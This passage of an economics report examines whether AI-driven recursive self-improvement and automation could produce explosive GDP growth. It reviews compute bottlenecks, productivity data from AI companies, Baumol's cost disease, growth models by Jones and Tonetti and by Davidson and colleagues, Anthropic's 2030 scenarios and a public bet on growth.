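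### Chips for experiments

AI researchers need a lot of computing to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate by Josh You that only about 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. Most of the rest went to experiments. If a company had a million AI researchers and no more chips than before, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

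Whitfill and Wu get two estimates of σ between research staff and chips, 2.58 and roughly zero, by interpreting the same kind of data in two ways. The high estimate counts all the computing a company uses for research. If it is right, companies have found it easy to replace chips with people, and a shortage of chips wouldn't stop the loop.

The low estimate assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If the largest run becomes ten times as big, a useful experiment does too, and the same chips can run only a tenth as many. Under this assumption, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips. Chan and colleagues note that more efficient software doesn't solve the problem by itself, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion.

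So the disagreement is about whether small experiments can show what will work at large scale. They sometimes can, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But predicting how well a known method will perform is easier than discovering whether a new one will still work at a thousand times the scale.

Gains in training efficiency that depend on scale might run out if computing stopped growing, and most past gains appear to be of this kind. Hans Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, and attributed a factor of 2,700 to changes whose benefits grow with scale. Changes that help equally at any scale contributed a factor of only about 2.6, which is the figure behind the lowest row in Tadepalli's estimates.

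*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests another explanation. Researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more computing power every year. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have looked for different improvements, and nobody knows how many they would have found. An AI company could test this by giving some teams extra AI researchers and others extra chips, although that would be expensive.

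### What AI companies have observed

The same paper roughly calculates whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain its own acceleration. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. The loop would be strong enough if each additional point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

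Claude Opus 4.8 scores sixteen points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, which would mean a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, so the true figure is probably below 9%. But it is an average over the whole period, and the latest points may have raised productivity more than the early ones.

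Companies have published more about how much work AI automates than about how much it speeds up research. Chan and colleagues report figures from Anthropic showing that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If AI did 26% of the work without taking any human time and people did the rest at their old speed, research effort would rise by only about 35%. AI also helps with the other 74%, so the real gain could be larger, but the share of work automated doesn't measure how much larger.

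Other published figures also measure how much companies use AI, not how much faster their research advances. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that goes to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in 2026 estimated that AI made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

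In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This is some evidence that AI can contribute judgement as well as code.

Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains so far are too small to set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. Their conclusion relies on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, so it isn't independent confirmation. Even a clear speed-up in AI progress wouldn't show that the acceleration could sustain itself, because companies are also adding staff and chips, and a one-time jump in research effort could have the same effect. With λ at 0.75, doubling the pace of progress takes about 2.5 times the research effort, which AI would supply by doing 60% of the work at almost no cost.

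Such a jump could wear off if AI is much better at some kinds of improvement than others. Suppose a company splits its computing evenly between two processes, and AI can cut the computing needed for one to almost nothing but can't improve the other. Overall efficiency nearly doubles, then stops improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this a growth spurt and expects the largest gains where results are easy to check.

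### From AI research to other research

Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI software might improve only a narrow set of abilities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes the abilities that AI needs to improve its own algorithms from the broader abilities that other work requires. The acceleration depends only on the first kind. AI could become extremely good at programming, mathematics and making training cheaper while improving slowly at chemistry or running a company, where good data are scarce and results take longer to check. Narrow progress might eventually help with the broader abilities, for example if AI discovered how to learn from far fewer examples.

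If the abilities do carry over, the loop could supply an enormous amount of AI research effort. Davidson and Houlden illustrate this with six years of AI progress, using a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt. A company starts with 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, and ends with 30 million much more capable systems, each thinking 120 times as fast. Counting only speed and numbers, the company goes from the equivalent of 900,000 human researchers to 3.6 billion, about 360 times as many as the world has now.

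If research needed only thinking, a century of technological progress in a decade would take about 254 times today's research effort, sustained throughout the decade. A software burst could supply that much thinking within a year or two, provided that the company moved its AI systems from AI research to research in other fields. The systems would then need laboratories, materials and patients, as human researchers do.

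## Would faster discovery raise GDP as fast?

A burst of AI software progress could supply enough thinking for a century of discoveries in a decade, and researchers might make those discoveries if they had enough laboratories. GDP would probably rise more slowly, because a discovery adds nothing to GDP until firms use it to produce something that people buy. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links, which are essential tasks that many economists think will hold growth back for a long time, even if AI improves very quickly.

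### From a discovery to measured output

Somebody first has to develop the discovery into a product that works outside the laboratory and sells for more than it costs to make. In some industries a regulator then has to approve it, which is partly why a new drug takes about eight years. Firms have to buy new equipment, and they often wait until the old equipment wears out. They also have to reorganise their work around the new equipment, and customers have to want what it produces.

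American factories took about forty years to go through these steps with electricity. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street Station began supplying power to lower Manhattan in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and their share reached about half only around 1920.

Many factories that switched early to electricity gained little. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to each machine. Owners often replaced the engine with a big electric motor and changed nothing else. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of lining them up under a shaft. That often required a new building. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the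 1920s.

Jones estimates that electricity and computers each took about fifty years to change the economy. He also points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after a 2005 race first showed that they could work.

AI should spread faster than electric motors did, because a new model can reach every customer on the day of its release. But The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that workers used generative AI for only 5.7% of their work hours in mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024. If AI had made those hours 50% more productive, output would have risen by less than 3%. These figures are already out of date, because the AI agents of late 2026 can take over much longer tasks, but they show how far the use of AI can lag behind what it can do.

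Reorganisation can lower measured productivity at first. A firm that pays its staff to redesign their work has higher costs now and no extra output until later. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, and SiliconANGLE's *Measuring what matters* (2025) applies it to companies that have spent heavily on AI but gained little. Proponents can use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing result unless they say when the gains should appear.

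Very fast discovery could itself delay investment. Suppose a battery factory takes two years to build and another eight to earn back its cost. If a much better battery design appears every year, the factory will be obsolete long before then, and investors may prefer to wait.

### Why the fastest sectors shrink

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that playing a Beethoven string quartet takes as many musicians and as much of their time as it did when Beethoven was alive. A factory worker produces many times more than one did then. Musicians' pay has had to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or few people would play for a living, so concerts have become expensive compared with manufactured goods. This effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, also means that the things people get better at producing become cheap and often take up a smaller share of spending.

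That matters for GDP because GDP growth is an average across sectors, weighted by how much people spend on each. Suppose 20% of spending goes to a sector where productivity grows by 20% a year, the rest goes to sectors where it grows by 1%, and σ between the two kinds of product is 0.5, so one is a poor replacement for the other. GDP growth then starts at 4.8% a year. After ten years, the fast sector receives less than 10% of spending, and GDP growth is down to 2.8%. After twenty years, GDP growth is only 1.8%, even though productivity in the fast sector is still growing by 20% a year and is about 38 times its starting level.

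If σ were above 1, people would spend a growing share of their income on the cheaper products, and growth would speed up instead.

The cost disease has been mild so far. Nordhaus (2021) estimated in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that shifts in spending had slowed American growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. But the effect gets stronger as the productivity gap between sectors widens, and a century of progress in a few sectors would widen it greatly.

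Computers have followed Baumol's pattern. According to Jones and Tonetti, a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of US private-sector income that goes to the owners of computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3%, because the price of computing power fell faster than firms found new uses for it.

### Unlimited software and unlimited thinking

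Jones and Tonetti calculate how much US GDP would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. They use the weak-links formula that also applies to research, but here s is those tasks' share of GDP. For software, s is about 2%. For thinking, they suppose that machines take over half of all paid work, which makes s about a third.

| σ | Gain in GDP from unlimited software | Gain in GDP from unlimited thinking |
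|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 0.9 | 20% | about 3,700% |

The software figures are small because a hospital with free and perfect software would still need nurses, beds and drugs. For unlimited thinking at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the paper reports a gain of 18%, but its formula gives 19%. Spread over ten years, either gain would add less than two percentage points a year to growth. At σ = 0.75, unlimited thinking would add about 13 points a year. σ would have to be about 0.83 for unlimited thinking to bring a century of GDP growth by itself.

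They chose 0.3 because studies of how easily machines replace workers mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and they expect σ between tasks to be lower still.

The calculation leaves out two things that would make the gain larger. First, displaced office workers could take other jobs. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would rise from 19% to about 48%. Second, unlimited thinking would include research, and new discoveries could make the remaining tasks more productive. The 19% is therefore an estimate of what abundant thinking would do with today's technology, not of the effect of a century of discoveries.

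### What automation did from 1950 to 2023

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much of past growth depended on machines taking over new tasks. No statistical agency records which tasks machines took over or when, so they used OpenAI's Deep Research, a language model that searches for and summarises sources. It listed the essential tasks in each sector and classified them, decade by decade, as done by people or machines. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950, and have since taken over roughly 2% of the remaining human tasks each year.

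In Jones and Tonetti's model, automating a task doesn't raise productivity at first, because a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same. Productivity rises afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker mostly doesn't. Jones and Tonetti suggest comparing a college graduate of today with one from 1950, both without a computer. Today's graduate would probably be little better at writing an essay or inverting a matrix. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do.

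They then suppose that automation had stopped in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the same rate on the tasks they already did. At least 87% of the growth in private-sector TFP between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Better machines would have kept lowering the cost of those tasks until it was a negligible share of total costs, and further improvement would then have added little to TFP.

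The 87% is much less certain than it looks. With σ at 0.1, the lost growth falls to 57%. The language model's judgements matter even more. If machines took over tasks at only half the rate the model estimated, their estimated lead over people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and little would remain of the result. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to check its consistency, but consistent answers about what factories did in 1960 could still be wrong.

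If the estimate is roughly right, discoveries that improve existing machines would raise GDP much less than discoveries that let machines do new kinds of work.

### More research or more workers?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett go further in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), arguing that research won't be the main way AI raises output. US output per hour of work rose by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. TFP growth contributed 0.8 percentage points of that, and they credit private and public R&D with about half of TFP's contribution. R&D therefore explains only about a fifth of the growth in output per hour, while about half of the growth came from giving each worker more equipment (capital deepening).

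The US also spends about twenty times as much on other labour as on research labour. They argue that a company with an AI system that could do any job would therefore earn far more by having it do ordinary work than research. Firms could reinvest the extra output in machines, and growth could reach ten times its present rate or more.

They also argue that an AI system that could do all of a researcher's work could probably do most other people's work too, and would already have changed the economy. From a list of fourteen tasks that medical scientists do, they judged that only six need nothing but abstract reasoning, including just one of the five most important. The other four involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or planning long studies.

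Erdil and Barnett's accounting somewhat understates the contribution of research, because some of the growth they credit to capital is an indirect effect of better technology. Allowing for this would raise R&D's share of growth from about 20% to about 30%. Past shares are also a weak guide to a world in which research effort rises a few hundredfold while everything else grows normally.

*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives reasons to expect AI research to be automated early. AI researchers are very well paid, so replacing them is worth a lot even if the first capable systems are expensive to run. Their work also involves little regulation and a lot of trial and error, and AI companies understand it better than any other job. These are good reasons to expect a software feedback loop before robots work in hospitals, but they don't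 rebut the claim about GDP, because the AI industry's own research is a tiny part of the economy.

If Erdil and Barnett are right, GDP could grow very fast without a century's worth of discoveries, because machines would do most of the work.

### Factories that build factories

The simplest case for very fast GDP growth is that robots could remove the need for workers altogether. In Solow's model, growth from investment runs out because each worker can use only so many machines. If machines do all the work, doubling the number of machines doubles output, and investment can raise output indefinitely. Growth then depends on three numbers:

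growth of output = share of output invested × yearly output per unit of capital − share of capital that wears out

Suppose robots do all the work, a factory with its robots costs as much as it produces in three years, and 5% of it wears out each year. If people invest 22% of output, the economy grows by only 2.3% a year. If they invest half of output, it grows by almost 12%. If robots become so cheap that a factory costs only one year's output, it grows by 17% with the original 22% invested. Full automation therefore leads to a growth explosion only if the machines are cheap compared with what they make, or if people give up a lot of consumption to build more of them.

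MacAskill and Moorhouse's industrial explosion depends on cheap machines. Their automated factories would double in number about every two and a half years, which is growth of 32% a year. If people consumed half the output that would otherwise go into new factories, growth would fall to about 15%. Both rates are forecasts of physical output, and the cost disease applies to them. If factories and construction make up 15% of the economy and grow by 32% a year while everything else grows by 1%, GDP growth starts below 6%. It then falls as manufactured goods get cheaper, unless robots also take over services.

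The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* includes a measure of how close industries are to producing without people. It estimates how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital rather than to workers, across the whole supply chain. In a factory system that could reproduce itself without labour, owners of capital would receive the whole dollar. Their share in electronics is flat or slightly falling. The highest share in any industry is also flat, and lower than it was earlier this century.

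In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu points out that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10% a year. China grew by about 10% a year for three decades. So people can build factories, move workers and reorganise firms fast enough to sustain that growth, which weakens the idea that diffusion always takes fifty years. But China could copy equipment and methods that already worked elsewhere, while an economy at the frontier would have to develop its own.

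### Five assumptions and a bet

Moll and Imas accept that standard growth models allow explosive growth. But they argue that double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years would require all of the following:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy a lot of economic value.
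5. Technology grows explosively because AI automates research.

They think it extremely unlikely that all five will hold, so their baseline is only 4 to 5% a year. They say the uncertainty is enormous and that they aren't making a forecast.

The second assumption concerns the cost disease again. People may keep paying for land, for messy jobs that machines do badly, and for services they want from a human being. If so, a growing share of spending would go to things that AI can't make cheaper.

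The third concerns who would have the money to buy all this output. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argues that an economy based on mass production must decline if machines replace its workers, because the workers are also its customers. Across the whole economy, though, income that workers lose goes to somebody else, mostly the owners of the machines. Output would be lower if those owners wanted to save much more than firms wanted to invest, and firms have little reason to expand if they expect few customers. This is a real danger, but governments can avoid it by taxing and redistributing income.

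Jones points out that weak links may bring the harms of AI sooner than its benefits. AI has to strengthen nearly every link before the benefits are large, but a cyberattacker needs to break only one, such as the payment system.

The five assumptions aren't equally necessary. Growth from self-reproducing factories doesn't need the fifth assumption, because accumulating machines is enough if they are cheap. Erdil and Barnett's route to fast growth hardly relies on it either. The first is much harder to do without, since growth of 10% a year can't come from a small part of the economy for long.

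Moll bet on his view in August 2026. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he pays MacAskill $40,000 if US real GDP per person rises by at least 15% within a year at any point before the end of 2033. Otherwise, MacAskill pays him $10,000. The rise is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Three other people have joined on the same terms, bringing the total stakes to $240,000 against $60,000.

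At these odds, the bet favors MacAskill's side if the chance of such a year is above 20% and Moll's side if it is below. MacAskill can therefore take the bet even if he thinks he will probably lose. He could lose and still be right about a century of technological progress in a decade, because that decade might begin after 2033, or its discoveries might take years to raise GDP.

Optimists mostly reply that the obstacles will fall sooner than economists expect. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation will arrive earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Jones's own account of weak links suggests one reason the obstacles could fall early. A weak link is scarce, so whoever supplies it earns a high return. If a single rule held back a tenth of US output, it would cost roughly $3 trillion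 a year, and firms, voters and rival countries would have strong reasons to get around it.

Incentives of this kind have a mixed record. Covid vaccines arrived quickly once governments wanted them badly enough. But restrictions on building homes in expensive cities have lasted for decades because existing homeowners benefit from them and vote, even though builders could earn fortunes if the rules changed. High stakes probably shorten delays, but least where the people who benefit from an obstacle also control it.

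### What GDP leaves out

GDP measures what people pay for things, which can be far less than the things are worth to them. In a calculation about how much to spend on AI safety, Jones values avoiding one death at $10 million. On that basis, a treatment that cut a person's risk of dying by one percentage point would be worth $100,000, more than annual US GDP per person. If the treatment cost $1,000, it would add about $1,000 to GDP.

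A century of medical progress could therefore improve lives enormously with little effect on GDP. Conversable Economist (2026), the blog of an economics journal editor, suggests that several more decades of healthy life might matter more than any effect AI has on economic output. Moll and Imas also expect that GDP will not include some of AI's benefits.

This is a good reason to care about discoveries that don't show up in GDP, but it doesn't support forecasts of 20% GDP growth, because GDP excludes these benefits.

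### Signs in the statistics

Nordhaus proposed tests for whether an economy is approaching a "singularity", meaning growth that keeps accelerating because information technology improves so fast. If machines were starting to replace labour throughout the economy, productivity growth, capital's share of income, and the share of capital made up of computers and software should all rise. He also looked for easy substitution between capital and labour, a rising ratio of capital to output, and rapid productivity growth that official statistics miss.

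With data up to about 2015, only two of the six tests came out positive. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising, but slowly. In Nordhaus's model, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income, and at the recent pace that would happen around 2100.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has updated the exercise. It dropped the test of substitution because current estimates are hard to maintain, and the test of unmeasured productivity because it lacked regular data. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output, which could move either way in an economy that ran on machines. It added other indicators, including interest rates and electricity generation. In July 2026, two of its twelve indicators gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. Overall, the lab judged that there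 was "no decisive evidence".

The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and R&D in the capital stock. Both have been rising since long before modern AI. The lab's method compares each indicator with its trend level in 2010, so an old trend that continues can eventually count as strong evidence. Growth in output, TFP and output per hour would show a transformation most directly, and all three were neutral.

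American productivity has since looked better. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the first official estimate for that quarter, as an annual rate. A month later the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised the figure to 4.9%, the highest since 2020. Such a large revision makes the quarterly figure weak evidence of a trend. Output per hour was up 2.4% from a year earlier. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947.

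Some economists already see the effect of AI in such figures. Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics concluded that AI was making "a large contribution", because output in information and communication technology had risen while employment in the sector fell (Fortune, 2026). AI could plausibly show up there first. In manufacturing, by contrast, output per hour was 0.1% lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. Workers' share of output in the business sector outside farming fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This is consistent with a shift from labour to machines, but it also continues an older decline.

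Output per hour growing at 2.4% a year takes about 29 years to double. A century of GDP growth in a decade would require growth about nine times as fast.

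## What growth rates do models of the whole economy predict?

Several recent models combine research, automation and production to predict GDP growth. Their predictions for the next few decades range from growth of just over 2% a year to output becoming infinite. Most use much the same idea production function. They differ mainly in how quickly machines take over human work and whether progress in one field of research speeds up the others.

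### From past automation to future growth

Jones and Tonetti followed their study of American automation since 1950 with a simulation of the future, in which machines also take over research. It combines an idea production function with equations for how good machines and people are at each task:

growth of ideas = constant × (research spending)^λ × (stock of ideas)^(−β)

machine productivity at task i = (stock of ideas)^4.13 × f(i)

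worker productivity at any task = (stock of ideas)^0.5

Here λ is 1 and β is 3. The function f(i) is high for tasks that suit machines and low for tasks that don't, such as helping a confused patient with dementia at night. The stock of ideas grows by 1% a year at first, so machines improve by about 4.1% a year and people by 0.5%. Jones and Tonetti chose the 0.5% partly by introspection.

At first, machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research and another 20% on new machines. More ideas lead to better machines, more automation and higher output, and higher output pays for more research.

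The remaining human tasks hold output back because tasks are poor substitutes for one another (σ is only 0.3). If machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks and nothing else changed, output would rise about 3.6-fold. A century of GDP growth is a 7.2-fold rise, which would require machines to be infinitely productive at about 99% of tasks.

### Does the loop strengthen or fade?

Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of this loop in one number, Φ. It measures how much further output eventually rises after an initial rise of 1% has passed once through research and back into production:

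Φ = (λ/β) × (0.5 + 4.13 × s/(1 − s))

Here, s is the long-run share of income that goes to owners of capital, about 36% in the main version of the model.

Suppose output rises by 1%. Research spending also rises by 1%, which eventually increases the stock of ideas by a third of a per cent, because λ/β is 1/3. Each 1% increase in ideas raises output by 0.5% through better workers and by about 2.35% through better machines, including the additional machines that people buy with the extra output. The total is about 2.85%, and a third of that is 0.95%, so Φ is 0.95.

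Each further pass adds 95% as much as the one before. The gains shrink, but so slowly that the original 1% eventually becomes about 20%. With Φ below 1, growth settles at a steady rate:

long-run growth of income per person = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

With the population growing by 1% a year, Φ = 0.95 gives long-run growth of 19% a year. That is just short of a century of GDP growth in a decade, but the economy would take far longer than a century to reach that rate. The long-run rate also depends heavily on Φ, and would be 9% if Φ were 0.9 and 4% if Φ were 0.8.

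If Φ is above 1, each pass adds more than the last and growth explodes. Modest changes in the assumptions would raise Φ from 0.95 to above 1. Owners of capital received 42% of income in 2023, and if they kept that share, Φ would be about 1.16. Jones and Tonetti also give a rougher formula that depends directly on σ, in which raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 gives a Φ of 1.3.

But pushing Φ above 1 might make little difference for a very long time. Under a simplified equation in the paper, the time until an explosion is 1/((Φ − 1) × current growth) years, or about 300 years if Φ is 1.16 and growth is 2%. How fast machines improve matters much more to people alive today than whether Φ is above 1.

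### Two simulated futures

The figures so far are for a future in which AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. In that future, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than if growth had stayed at 2%.

The second future assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry. Their lead over people grows by 9.5 percentage points a year instead of 3.6, and they initially automate 4% of the remaining human tasks each year. Φ is 2.06. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

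Jones and Tonetti call even this explosion notably slow. It comes 23 years after the start in the simplified equation, which leaves out part of the model, and nearly 40 years after the start in the full simulation. The full simulation takes longer because of the last tasks that humans still do.

They tested what happens if people always keep 3% of tasks. Once machines are abundant in all the other tasks, growth falls back to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at the tasks they have left. In the slower future, the economy's path looks the same for about 75 years whether or not people keep those tasks, so data from the next few decades might not show whether there are any tasks that people will always do.

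The simulations start in 2020, when income per person in the fast-growth simulation is already growing by 4.2% a year. But American output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019. So growth hasn't matched the fast simulation so far, and if the faster growth starts later, the dates in that simulation have to be pushed back too.

In slides from May, Jones also revised the numbers from the March 2026 version of the paper, leaving the slow future almost unchanged but making the fast one considerably faster.

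| Fast future | March 2026 version | May 2026 slides |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| Growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Rise in income per person, 2040–2050 | about 3.8-fold | about 9-fold |

The last row follows from how far income rises above its old trend in each version. A ninefold rise is more than a century of ordinary growth, so the May simulation produces a century of GDP growth in a decade, during the 2040s. The March version doesn't do so until the 2050s. A July post on the blog Bayesian Investor gives the newer version's σ as 0.2. A lower σ alone would slow growth, so other inputs must have changed too.

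The slides came about a month after the March version but move such a decade forward by about ten years, which is a good reason not to take any of the dates literally. Jones and Tonetti describe the simulations as inherently speculative. They consider the two futures extremes and expect something in between.

### What the simulations leave out

Coey criticised an earlier version of the paper in which output was only 4% higher by 2040. Coey observed that the model's building blocks would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago.

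One objection is that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern. In reality, people would make the most money by working on whatever was holding production back. If robots that could rewire old buildings were worth trillions of dollars, a lot of research would go into them. Weak links would then disappear faster than in the model, though some tasks may be hard to automate however much people spend on them.

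Coey also points out that the model can't represent AI improving AI, because it doesn't separate software research from other research and so can't give it a faster feedback loop of its own. The model rules out a sudden jump in AI research effort by assuming that research always receives the same share of output. Research effort can't rise 254-fold, as a century of technological progress in a decade would require, unless output rises 254-fold first. The model's slow growth is therefore evidence about how weak links affect ordinary automation, but little evidence about whether cheap AI researchers could bring that much progress so quickly.

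Coey also suggests adding digital workers that multiply as companies invest in AI. This might change the results less than Coey expects, because machines in the model can already replace people completely at any task they do more cheaply. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they improved or multiplied faster than other machines. The fast future already assumes faster improvement, but AI could exceed that pace, which is based on the history of the computer industry.

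Coey quotes the economists' saying that "it takes a model to beat a model", and admits that extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

Bayesian Investor mostly accepts the equations but disputes the inputs, and expects AI to exceed human productivity at every economically necessary task, including physical ones, by about 2030. The value of σ would then hardly matter, because none of the weak links would be human. Bayesian Investor's evidence is that AI can complete increasingly long computer tasks and that some robots have shown dexterity in demonstrations. The step from computer tasks to physical ones is the weak part of this argument, and almost all of the disagreement about growth depends on it.

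### When one field of research speeds up another

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) supplies much of what Coey found missing. Its model links research sectors in an "innovation network", in which progress or automation in one sector can make research in the others more productive.

Two feedback loops run through this network. In the technological loop, progress in one research sector directly helps research in others. For example, better software produces better AI researchers, which can design better chips, and those chips can run more AI researchers. In the economic loop, new technology raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

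A simplified network with three sectors shows how this condition works. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from Davidson and colleagues' calibration. AI research effort depends on how good AI software is, how much computing a dollar buys and how much people spend on chips. Suppose this effort rises by 1%. If AI does 5% of chip research and can replace people there fairly easily, total chip research effort rises by 0.05%. Bloom and colleagues' data imply a λ/β of about 5 for chips, so chips eventually become 0.25% better, which raises AI research effort by another 0.25%. The table shows the same calculation for every sector and adds up the results.

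| Sector | Share of research that AI does | λ/β | Further rise in AI research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 100% | 0.8 | 0.80% |
| Chips | 5% | 5 | 0.25% |
| Everything else | 5% | 0.32 | 0.02% |
| Total | | | 1.07% |

The last sector helps only by making the economy richer, so that people can buy more chips. The figure for this sector includes the effect of the extra capital that better technology leads to.

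The total is above 1%, so the loop sustains its own acceleration. Software's feedback loop would fade by itself, because its λ/β of 0.8 is below 1, but the loop across the whole network can still explode. In this example, software's λ/β has to be only about 0.73 for that to happen.

Nearly all of the extra strength comes from chips. If their λ/β were 2 instead of 5, the total would fall to 0.92% and the loop would fade. The figure of 5 comes from decades when engineers kept finding ways to shrink transistors, and it might be much lower for future improvements in chips.

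In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, based on recent trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years, meaning that the equations reach infinity at a finite date. Physical limits would stop the process before then, so the result is best read as growth speeding up enormously for a while.

They find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result as long as AI keeps taking over tasks fast enough. That condition is demanding. If σ is 0.5, unlimited AI at 5% of a sector's research tasks can raise that sector's effort by at most about 11%, even if everyone who did those tasks moves to the other 95%. After that, the sector adds nothing more to the loop unless AI's share of tasks rises to 20%, then 50%, and so on.

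A singularity in software wouldn't necessarily cause one in GDP, because even unlimited software would add little to GDP by itself. GDP would explode only if the new software quickly led to better machines and more automation in the rest of the economy.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, ask the narrower question of what AI could do to the US economy by 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude, published the paper in September 2026. Anton Korinek is Anthropic's head of transformative AI economic studies, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). Charles Jones is the Stanford economist who developed the semi-endogenous model.

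Anthropic benefits if businesses expect AI to be very productive, and some of the paper's inputs come from the company's own data on how people use Claude. But the paper lists every input with its source, and Anthropic offers an interactive version in which anyone can change them. The paper assigns no probabilities to its scenarios, so they aren't forecasts.

Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect about 14% of the work people did, and that people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. They call the 14% conservative, partly because they count work at half weight if AI only assists with it. All three scenarios start from these figures.

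| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that which AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Productivity in that work (without AI = 1) | 1.35 | 1.57 | 2.2 |
| GDP compared with a world without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of all cognitive work by 2030. Workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Cognitive wages are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while other wages are 34% higher because workers such as electricians and builders become relatively scarce.

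Growth reaches 15% only at the end of the period, in 2030, because AI use is rising fastest then. Between 2024 and 2030 GDP rises by 49% in total, or about 7% a year on average, and almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. Even if 15.4% growth lasted a decade, it would equal only about 72 years of ordinary growth. It probably wouldn't last in this model, because cognitive jobs make up only 62% of employment and the model has no robots to take over the rest. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for that reason.

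Hardly any of this growth comes from research. In all three scenarios, faster discovery adds well under 1% to output per worker by 2030, because physical tasks still limit research, ideas get harder to find as technology improves (β is 3.1), and extra research takes years to accumulate into much better technology. So an economy could grow by 15% a year with almost no acceleration in technological progress, because AI does a lot of ordinary work.

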